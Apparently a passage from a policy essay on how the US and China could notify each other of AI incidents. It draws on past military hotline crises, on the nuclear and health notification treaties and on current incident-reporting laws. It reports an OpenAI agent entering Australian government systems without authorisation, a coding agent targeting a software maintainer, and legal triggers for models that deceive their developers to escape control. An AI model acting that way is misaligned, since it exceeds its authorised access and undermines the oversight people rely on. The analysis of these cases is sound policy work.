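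On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days after they made an emergency landing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* that the Chinese foreign ministry was not accepting the embassy's calls. Freeman and McFarland put the delay at 12 hours. Tang (2009), then the foreign minister, writes in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that a senior official met Prueher the same day to protest. Both accounts can be true, because Tang puts the collision at 9.07 in the morning, and 12 hours later it was still the same day. An American diplomat gives an innocent explanation for the silence in ADST's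 *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), recalling that it was a Sunday, nobody was at the ministry, and it had no 24-hour operations centre.

The sources disagree more sharply about whether George W. Bush tried to call Jiang. In his memoir, Bush described "several agonizing days" of trying to reach him, and The Wire China (2021) reports around 12 attempts. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in Bush's National Security Council, gives the same number in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. But Cole (2001), in *China*, reported that same month that Bush credited the crew's release to his decision not to telephone. A *Newsweek* story reposted by Digital Journal also reported that his advisers judged a call premature. If the calls had failed, the White House would have had some reason to tell reporters that it had never tried. Telephone logs could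 show whether it did.

Calls at lower levels also failed. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, US officials called and nobody answered, a former navy adviser recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two sides spoke about 24 hours later. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them. The drone seizure is the most like an AI incident of these cases, and Washington does not seem to have tried the Defense Telephone Link.

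When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart. According to Elmgren and Koh, Beijing cancelled other military talks but left the telephone link dormant without ever formally suspending it.

In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with Chinese Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, who declined. The Chinese ministry said the Americans had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" (Washington Times, 2023). China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had gone astray (NHPR, *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*, 2023), while Washington called it a spying device. A call from Beijing before the balloon reached American airspace would have been the kind of notification that people now propose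 for AI.

The main exception is Milley's call in October 2020, when he assured the Chinese military that no surprise attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and later confirmed to senators that he had made both calls. Freeman and McFarland partly credit participants in unofficial talks, who had told the Pentagon what the Chinese feared.

### Reading the silence

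In 1999 and 2023, Washington called about something it had already done to China. In 2020, it was addressing a fear that Chinese commanders already had. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* concludes from such cases that, as a rule, Beijing answers calls when its leaders fear escalation and ignores them when they don't. Wang Xue, a Nanjing University scholar quoted there, adds that China refuses calls to show resolve and pressure the other side.

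If that is right, silence from Beijing is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose the jammed port is American, and Washington asks Beijing about the freight agents. Chinese leaders who know they have attacked nobody may see no emergency and leave the question until Monday, so the American defence minister would hear nothing even though China was innocent. Beijing is more likely to answer if the port is Chinese and Washington calls to explain, because Beijing would then be the frightened side.

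The Chinese system also makes quick replies difficult. Freeman and McFarland write that nobody in it wants to speak to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, and that a junior official who spoke sooner could face accusations of foreign influence. They relay Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based line on which staff could acknowledge a message without formally answering it. An acknowledgement would at least tell the minister that somebody had read her question, but it would not get her an answer, as the crew of the Chinese ship showed in 2016.

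China lets battalion and brigade commanders on its disputed border with India use at least six hotlines to discuss small clashes immediately, according to the Jamestown Foundation. China's leaders presumably approved those conversations in advance. Engineers on an AI channel would need the same standing permission, because they could not get approval during an outage.

### What the Soviet line did in 1967

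According to the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note*, the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Three days later, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast, and the US fleet launched armed aircraft towards the scene. Egypt was a Soviet ally, and officers in Moscow could have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

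According to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a State Department official telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10.15 Washington time to say that the aircraft were coming only to investigate. He did not yet know who had attacked the ship. At 11.00 he rang back to say it was Israel. President Lyndon Johnson's message to Premier Alexei Kosygin went out on the hotline at 11.17 and reached Moscow at 11.24. Kosygin replied at 12.20 that he had passed the news to Egypt's president.

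In the U.S. State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, called this a "very successful use" of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Yet Johnson's message was partly wrong. It gave investigation as the aircraft's sole purpose, but the pilots' orders also allowed them to destroy attackers if necessary. The fleet's order recalling the strikes is timed at 10.40, well before the message went out. Kosygin needed to know whether the aircraft were going to attack Egypt, and the message was right about that, since the pilots had orders to stay clear of land.

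Israeli officers told the American naval attaché within about two hours that they had hit the ship by mistake. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that this speed might have avoided very serious consequences. Two days later the State Department told the ambassador that it could find "no satisfactory explanation" for the attack, according to the department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. The Americans doubted Israel's account of why the attack had happened, but they had quickly learned who did it and could stop suspecting Egypt or the Soviet Union.

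The hotline was less useful for other purposes. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) finds that neither side used the line in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent it, and that it was a poor way to negotiate. There were also misunderstandings. Johnson's first message opened with "Comrade Kosygin" because American operators had asked their Moscow colleagues how to address him, and the Russians wondered whether the president was mocking them.

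The evidence that hotlines worked with Moscow and fail with Beijing is thin on both sides. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either superpower used the line during the Cold War, and only the 1967 messages are readily open to scholars. The Chinese record consists of a handful of crises, described mostly by Americans. A refused call soon reaches the newspapers because the caller complains, while a call that eased tensions may stay secret for decades, so China's record could be somewhat better than it looks.

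The hotline may not have been decisive even on 8 June 1967. A telephone call had given the Soviet embassy the essential news more than an hour before the hotline message arrived, and that call alone might have been enough to keep Moscow calm.

### An explanation that Beijing did not believe

On 17 June 1999, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented the Chinese government with the results of the American inquiry into the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. This may be the fullest official account of a military accident ever given to a rival. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, traced the bombing to three failures. An intelligence officer had located a Yugoslav arms agency by extrapolating from house numbers on parallel streets, which put it about 300 metres from its real position. The databases of buildings to avoid still listed the embassy at its old address. None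 of the later reviews caught either mistake. Pickering brought maps and satellite photographs, admitted that early American statements had been contradictory, and offered payments to the injured and the families of the dead.

Foreign Minister Tang told the envoy that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was "hard for people to believe" that several people had all neglected their duties and that every level of review had missed the error.

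An honest account of an emergent agent outage would meet the same objection. To a suspicious official, "nobody was at fault" sounds like an excuse. A long chain of small causes is improbable beforehand, but so is any particular accident, so the official should ask whether a deliberate attack is a better explanation. Pickering tried that argument too, pointing out that bombing the embassy had damaged America's own diplomacy over Kosovo, but it takes some trust to find it convincing.

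### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that whether such a message can still carry information depends on how closely the sender and receiver agree about what the receiver should do.

Suppose a government knows how dangerous its accident is on a scale from 0 to 100. The other government considers every score equally likely and will respond in proportion to what it believes. If the sender always wants a response 10 points milder than the true score, it would understate any exact score, so the receiver could not believe one. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender can credibly convey only whether the score is above or below 70. The receiver answers "below" with a response of 35 and "above" with 85, the middle of each range.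 A sender whose accident scores exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by lying. Senders with lower scores prefer to say "below", and those with higher scores prefer "above". If the sender wanted a response 25 points milder, it could not credibly convey anything.

Governments may therefore report more honestly on a form with two levels of severity than on one with ten. The model also explains why governments can sometimes believe each other without proof. After a real accident, both sides want to avoid a war, so their interests are close. An attacker wants no response at all, so its word is worthless. The government receiving a warning doesn't know which of the two it is dealing with.

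In 1997 James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, described two ways a government can make its signals credible. It can sink costs, which means giving up something it won't get back whatever the other side does. Or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word. Fearon was writing about threats, where the aim is to look determined. For a warning, the sacrifice or penalty has to be greater for an attacker than for an innocent government. Mobilising an army, for example, is expensive but wouldn't reassure anyone.

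### What a notice and a silence are worth

Suppose the defence minister thinks a large outage has a 30 per cent chance of being an attack and a 70 per cent chance of being an accident, and that the rival sends a notice after 80 per cent of its accidents. The value of a notice then depends on how often the rival would send a false one after an attack.

| | Notice arrives | No notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
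| Accidents, out of 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Attacks, out of 30, if attackers send a false notice 10% of the time | 3 | 27 |
| Chance of attack | 5% | 66% |
| Attacks, out of 30, if attackers send a false notice 80% of the time | 24 | 6 |
| Chance of attack | 30% | 30% |

If attackers rarely lie, a notice lowers the minister's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 per cent to about 5, and silence raises it to about 66. If attackers lie as readily as innocent governments tell the truth, her estimate stays at 30 per cent whether or not she receives a notice, so the channel doesn't help her judge the risk.

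The 66 per cent figure is troubling because it means silence makes an attack seem more likely, just as it would under a binding duty to report. Suppose the minister would retaliate whenever she thought an attack more likely than not. Without a system, she would stay at 30 per cent and hold back every time. With a good one, she would retaliate in all 41 silent cases, 14 of which are accidents. In a tense week, when she starts at 60 per cent, the system would instead reduce mistaken retaliation. She would retaliate after only eight accidents, whereas without the system she would retaliate after every event, including 40 accidents.

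The same agreement could therefore prevent most mistaken retaliation in a crisis but cause some in a quiet year. The two governments could reduce that danger by stating in advance that silence alone does not justify action.

Silence is especially misleading when the rival has not noticed its own accident. Suppose it learns of only half its accidents in time and reports 80 per cent of those. It would then send 28 notices and stay silent about 42 accidents. Only 39 per cent of the incidents it stayed silent about would be attacks, but a minister who overestimated what the rival knew would still put the figure at 66 per cent. A holding reply ("we know of nothing and are looking into it") would be nearly as weak as a bare denial. She would benefit more from knowing beforehand how long the other government usually takes to hear about a failure in a private company.

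Timing also matters because an attacker can write its false notice before the attack begins, while an innocent government first has to find out what is happening. If a port jams, a polished explanation one minute later deserves more suspicion than an incomplete one forty minutes later.

### What could make a notice credible

The most convincing technical details in a warning are those that let the victim end the outage. Other accurate details show only that the sender understands the outage, as an attacker would. Suppose AI agents are disrupting a port, and a rival state names a software identifier that all the misbehaving agents share. If the port's engineers block that identifier and the queue clears, the victim has reason to believe the rival was not attacking, because an attacker who shared the identifier would have ended its own attack.

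The same identifier may expose a company's customers or show criminals which agents are easy to disrupt. In June 1999, American officials faced a similar choice about how much to disclose. The CIA's *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* records that they met to discuss how to present the findings on the bombing, and considered whether to offer China a written report as well as a briefing.

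The sender could make its warning somewhat more credible by giving the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of its server logs, a short code that would no longer match if the logs were changed. The logs themselves could stay private until an agreed review. This would tie the sender's hands in Fearon's sense, because it could no longer alter the evidence without being detected. It would do little to help a minister who had to decide within an hour, before the logs could be reviewed.

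Offers of help are more persuasive when the sender can carry them out at home. For example, a government could offer to shut off the agents at a stated minute. This would reveal less than sharing logs, though a rival would learn how much control the government has over its companies. An offer to send engineers into the jammed port is much less persuasive, because the victim would be letting possible attackers into its systems. In 2001 the United States offered to help search for the missing Chinese pilot. Accepting would have meant more American forces in waters where Beijing wanted fewer of them.

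Governments also watch what the other side's forces do. Tang complains in his memoir that the first American statement after the Hainan collision did not mention the Chinese pilot, and that three US warships then lingered near the island. Keeping ships in port and aircraft on the ground can reassure the other side even when words are useless. In the earlier case, where attackers send a notice as often as innocent governments do, if an attacker would keep its forces quiet 30 per cent of the time and an innocent government 80 per cent, quiet bases would lower the chance of an attack from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent.

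A government can hold its forces back without disclosing how an AI system failed, and satellites can confirm much of this restraint. But the government will be less ready if its rival misreads the outage and strikes. Holding forces back also reveals little about whether a government intended an attack using only software.

Concern for its reputation might hold an attacker's rate of lying at 10 per cent instead of 80. A government that sent one false notice would not be believed in its next real accident, just as if it had faked an uncrewed boat's signal of lost control. That loss would outweigh the gain from deception in a small operation but not at the opening of a war, so reputation protects best against the less serious attacks.

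Routine use probably would not build such a reputation between Washington and Beijing. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but when a call concerned anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and then nothing happened. Chen (2023) argues in *A Crisis in Communication* that trust has to come first and that governments should keep the hotline for real emergencies. Years of regular meetings also did not keep Beijing from breaking off the maritime consultations of 1998.

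Exchanging greetings over a hotline only tests whether the line works. Neither side can be caught lying in a greeting, so greetings cannot build a record of honesty. Notices of small incidents could, if the other side's engineers could confirm each one from their own logs. For example, a government might report a faulty payment agent in March and a misbehaving booking program in May. However, a rival who collected a hundred such notices would have a fair idea of where the sender's systems tend to break. Keeping the notices confidential would limit the damage, but it would also make lying less risky, because only one other government would ever know.

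## Which incidents would count, and who would know in time?

A government can warn a rival only about an incident it knows about and recognises as reportable. The United States and China have published no rule for which AI incidents are reportable. Governments agreed on such rules for nuclear accidents in 1986 and for disease outbreaks in 2005.

### A treaty written after Chernobyl

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986).

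A state must give notice if an accident at one of the listed kinds of nuclear facility or activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The negotiators set no numerical threshold for "significance", so each government has to judge it. But because the conditions include "may" and "could", a government cannot wait until the material reaches another state before giving notice.

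The state must "forthwith" tell the affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" give a fuller account covering the facility, the assumed or established cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather, any protective measures and the likely course of events. The state has to report only what it knows at the time, and it updates the report at intervals. An AI agreement could copy these rules almost unchanged.

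The convention also covers accidents at private companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, which the 1971 agreement on nuclear weapons did not have to cover. Each state names a contact point that is always available, and a sender can mark details as confidential. The list of facilities includes any reactor "wherever located", so a submarine's reactor counts. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but states may voluntarily report other nuclear accidents.

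The main difficulty in applying this to AI is that an AI system, unlike a reactor, may not have a known location or a licensed operator. The Swedish measurements soon pointed towards the Soviet Union, which had a limited number of reactors to ask about. Other countries may also detect unusual traffic from an AI system, but the government of the country it seems to come from might have to ask thousands of companies to find the source.

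### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations of 2005 have two ways of deciding what to report to the World Health Organization (WHO). European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the parts that governments amended in 2024. States must always notify a case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

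- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify. A state must therefore report an unusual outbreak that is likely to spread, even if few people are ill. The question about restrictions is especially useful for AI because it makes officials consider how other governments will react. The equivalent question for an AI incident could be whether another government might mistake it for an attack.

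National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. So even if everyone follows the rules, 72 hours could pass between the report reaching the capital and the state notifying the WHO. In Britain, the health ministry must also approve the notice within those last 24 hours, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), a protocol for the office that sends it. That office answers its phone at any hour. If the WHO asks about an outbreak it heard of from another source, the office must at least acknowledge the question within 24 hours.

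Governments do not always meet these deadlines. The WHO asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. The regulations were binding but carried no penalty for a late reply.

The health system also has an intermediary, whereas a report on the US–China channel goes directly to the rival. The WHO generally withholds a government's notice from other states until it has declared an emergency or certain other conditions apply, so a government can report an early suspicion without telling its rivals. The United States might dislike the comparison anyway, since it rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations and left the WHO in January 2026.

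### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adapted ideas from health, finance and other fields into a test for AI incidents. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Does existing regulation exclude the field, as it often does with military uses?
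3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody extract a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to escalation at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale?
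6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

"Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means other countries don't need to act. The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents, some of them clusters of related events.

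| Incident | Outcome | Relevant detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage | Escalate | It met a condition for immediate escalation. |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without consent | Escalate | Assessors judged the images together. |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm followed, but much could have. |
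| Chatbot use was linked to psychological harm | Escalate | Assessors combined cases from several companies. |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified its operator or model. |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | They did not confirm that AI played a role. |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military uses were out of scope. |
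| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made material | Escalate | Assessors combined related campaigns. |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Chatbots from ten providers repeated some of it. |

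The framework excludes military cases because it adopts exclusions in existing regulation, although Gomez and colleagues propose none of their own. A channel that used the same test would not cover the stray drone Ruhl describes.

The Moltbook case is the closest to an outage caused by many agents. In under three minutes, researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at two or three on their scale and the potential harm at four or five. Labeling the case an alert seems right if engineers in other countries would receive the notice the same day. The label would be too weak if it sent the notice to a monthly bulletin, because the next person to find the database might not have been a researcher.

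The framework applies whether or not anyone intended the harm. Gomez and colleagues left intent out because officials can rarely establish it early, and because the health regulations apply to natural and deliberate outbreaks alike. This suits a warning channel, because its users would often have to send a message before they knew whether they were dealing with an attack.

But most of the five incidents rated "escalate" are poor candidates for such a channel. Three involved state-backed operations, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would direct to other channels. Sexual images and psychological harm can be very serious, but governments are unlikely to mistake them for the start of a war. A test for whether countries should cooperate is therefore too broad for deciding what rivals must urgently tell each other.

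Two of the results are also less certain than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm reached the required severity once assessors grouped the cases, but that neither reached level four in any single category on the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored three in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining these scores. The team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

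### How reporting rules miss incidents

The paper is more persuasive about the gaps in existing law. It relies mainly on comparing its criteria with the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, to identify four patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents.

Both laws usually require confirmed harm. A developer may discover that somebody has copied a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them, because the harm happens on other people's computers. By the time anybody connects the harm to the theft, it may be too late to stop it.

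The laws also treat each incident separately. Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour at its peak, and each might score only two or three for severity. Financial regulators already address this problem by requiring firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

Some thresholds are hard to apply in an emergency. Under the AI Act, a company may have to decide whether an incident infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could take its lawyers weeks. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to check, but they are so high that a breach causing psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them.

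The fourth pattern is harm that has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that number alone triggered a report, a report would always be due. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting a rise above an agreed normal rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Nobody yet has enough comparable data to set such rates for AI.

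Developers usually see a hazard first and have the least reason to report it, but they do not see every hazard. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found those campaigns, so an incident channel would need to accept their findings as well as company reports.

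### What companies already have to report

A government that wanted to warn another could use reports that companies must already send to their regulators. The table lists the deadline for the first report under each set of rules; fuller reports usually follow.

| Rules | What counts | First report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases |
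| EU code of practice, for the most capable general models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases |
| California's SB 53 | Some harmful thefts of models or losses of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
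| EU financial resilience rules (DORA) | Major technology failures at banks and other financial firms | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it learns of it |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | "Relatively large" or worse incidents, such as a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

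The EU code matters most for companies that have signed it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The start date of the deadlines for high-risk systems has been less certain, because the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems in November 2025.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A jammed port might cost companies far more than that in late deliveries without damaging any property. The trigger for deception is unusual because it does not require harm. A company must report a model that tricks its developer in order to escape its controls if this materially increases a catastrophic risk.

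DORA sets lower thresholds. An incident can qualify if it affects an important service and passes at least two of them, such as affecting over 10 per cent of a firm's clients, lasting more than 24 hours, reaching two or more EU countries or costing over €100,000. A payment failure could qualify whether or not AI caused it, so bank supervisors may hear of an AI incident before any AI regulator does.

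China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, but it is a general framework. The deadlines measured in hours come from cybersecurity reporting rules that took effect in November 2025. The rules also cover software faults and accidents, so an operator doesn't have to determine whether it was attacked before reporting. If a serious report goes first to a provincial office, that office has one more hour to inform the national regulator. A report on critical infrastructure can reach the national authorities in 90 minutes.

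### From a company to a foreign capital

A warning could take nearly three weeks to reach Beijing even if everyone obeyed the rules. Suppose a Californian developer finds that its model has damaged property worth more than $1 billion in China, in a way that SB 53 covers, and nobody is in immediate danger. The company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The state may pass the report to Washington, but the law sets no deadline. If this took two days, and federal officials then used the 72 hours that the health regulations allow, Beijing would receive the warning on the twentieth day.

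A Chinese developer would have four hours to report a serious incident, and the provincial office would have one hour to pass it on. If Beijing then took 72 hours, Washington would hear after 77 hours, a little over three days. This comparison makes the Chinese system look better than it is. Approval by senior leaders could take longer than 72 hours, and the rules mainly cover damage to networks and data in China, so a developer whose model caused trouble only abroad might decide that it had nothing to report.

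The injured country would probably notice first, whichever country the software came from. The operator of a Chinese port would have to report an outage within an hour, while the American company responsible might not yet know that its software was involved. The first useful message on the channel may therefore be a question from the injured country. An agreement could set a low threshold for such questions and require acknowledgement within minutes, rather than the 24 hours that the health regulations allow. The search for the responsible company would then start sooner than it would if the duty to report began only when the company found the fault itself.

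### Ninety-two days in Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline after an OpenAI model entered the Australian government's health statistics service. The account draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The model was running as an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of public versions, and its task was to research medical spending.

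| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed the address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the service, uses for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it four days later.

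Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

A stricter deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, as in California, it would have written two weeks sooner. A 24-hour deadline would have saved 28 days. A staffed contact point in Australia, like those in the nuclear and health agreements, could have saved most of the last nine days if OpenAI had known to use it. But more than half of the total delay came before OpenAI had recorded the intrusion. Deadlines that run from discovery don't affect that period, which only closer monitoring of the agents while they were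 running could have shortened.

The American government does not appear in this chain. A company wrote directly to an agency in an allied country, and even then the message sat in an inbox. A Chinese ministry that received the same email would also have had to work out whether it was genuine and whether Washington knew.

Probably none of the American rules required a report. There is no sign of injuries or of damage near $1 billion, and the deception trigger in SB 53 concerns a model that deceives its own developer. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that Albanese said the service held non-sensitive statistics. A test based only on known harm would therefore exclude the case.

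That would be a mistake if the same behaviour could recur elsewhere. On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed that another Australian agency had been affected, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). A government that had heard about the first intrusion in August could have searched its own systems for similar activity. The case should count as an incident, but one shared through routine technical exchanges rather than a leaders' hotline.

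### The Kimi leak and the direction of a warning

The data leak that Bessent described in October raises the question of who should warn whom. According to 張 (2026), *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, he said that the Chinese model Kimi had sometimes sent Chinese military weapons plans to Anthropic. He linked the leak to his claim that Chinese developers had copied results from American models, and said the facts were already public. The article doesn't say when the leak happened or how much data it involved, so the case is much more useful for testing rules than as an established account of what happened.

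If Bessent is right, the Chinese model failed and an American company received China's secrets. A duty to report failures of one's own models would then require China, the victim, to give notice. The nuclear convention would not, because it requires a state to give notice only when its accident may harm another state.

| Test | Intrusion in Australia | Kimi leak, as Bessent describes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
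| Possible significant harm to another state, as in the nuclear convention | Arguable, because the known harm was small | No, because the harm fell on China |
| Two of the four health questions, adapted to AI | Yes: it was unusual and crossed a border | Yes: it was serious and unusual |
| The criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Escalate if the developer lost control, otherwise probably an alert | Unclear, and a military exclusion might remove it |
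| Bessent's September test, an effect on national security | Probably not | Yes, but mainly on China's security |
| Might another government mistake it for a deliberate act? | Yes, especially if the target had been Chinese | Yes, if Beijing found the data first |

These judgements rest on incomplete public facts, and officials with access to the logs might reach different ones. The last row comes closest to what an incident channel is for. If an OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence, however unimportant the files were. A prompt explanation would have been worth sending even though the intrusion did almost no damage.

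The same test supports an American warning in the Kimi case. Chinese investigators who found weapons plans on their way to an American company might suspect espionage. Washington could tell them that the data had arrived unrequested, and Anthropic could preserve the records showing this. But American intelligence agencies would have an obvious reason to stay silent and keep reading the data. Bessent mentioned the leak on a talk show to embarrass Beijing, which is different from telling Beijing privately while the leak was still going on.

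A threshold based on possible misreading also requires officials to guess what a rival will see and think. They will sometimes guess wrong, particularly about a country they rarely speak to. A short list of incidents that always require notification would reduce the guessing. It could include an AI system entering the other country's government networks without authorisation, and any loss of control over an AI system that can reach that country's missile warning or nuclear command networks. A duty officer could apply both criteria before anyone knew the casualties or costs.

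## What notifying an emergent agent outage would require

A short list of reportable incidents works for cases like the Australian one, where investigators could trace an intrusion to one company's model. An emergent agent outage has no single model to name, and engineers may need hours to work out what happened. Recent accidental outages give some idea of how long that could take.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

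Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had a major failure at its data centres in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025. The failure began in the domain name system (DNS) records that give other computers the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of a second program apply these plans independently, so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. During routine cleanup, the other copy deleted the old plan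 because it was many generations out of date. That plan was now in use, so deleting it left the database without an address. No copy could apply another plan until engineers stepped in.

This failure resembles the port case, although AI agents played no part in it. Each program did roughly what its designers intended, and the harm came from the order in which the programs finished.

| Local time | Time since the start | Event |
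| --- | --- | --- |
| 11.48 p.m. | 0 | The database loses its address. |
| 12.38 a.m. | 50 minutes | Engineers trace the failure to the DNS records. |
| 2.25 a.m. | 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers finish restoring the records. |
| 4.14 a.m. | 4 hours 26 minutes | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the overloaded system that manages AWS's servers. |
| 9.36 a.m. | 9 hours 48 minutes | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that has been removing healthy equipment. |
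| 2.20 p.m. | 14 hours 32 minutes | The disruption ends. |

The engineers took 50 minutes to locate the fault, slightly less than the hour the defence minister has in the port case. That is close to a best case, because one company had written the software, owned the machines and could read every log.

Most of the outage came after engineers restored the database. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. It then tried to re-register them all at once, but each attempt timed out before it finished and added another to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. A government could have truthfully announced at 2.40 a.m. that it had repaired the fault, but to a suspicious rival the next twelve hours of failures could have looked like a second attack.

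### Agents and outages in 2026

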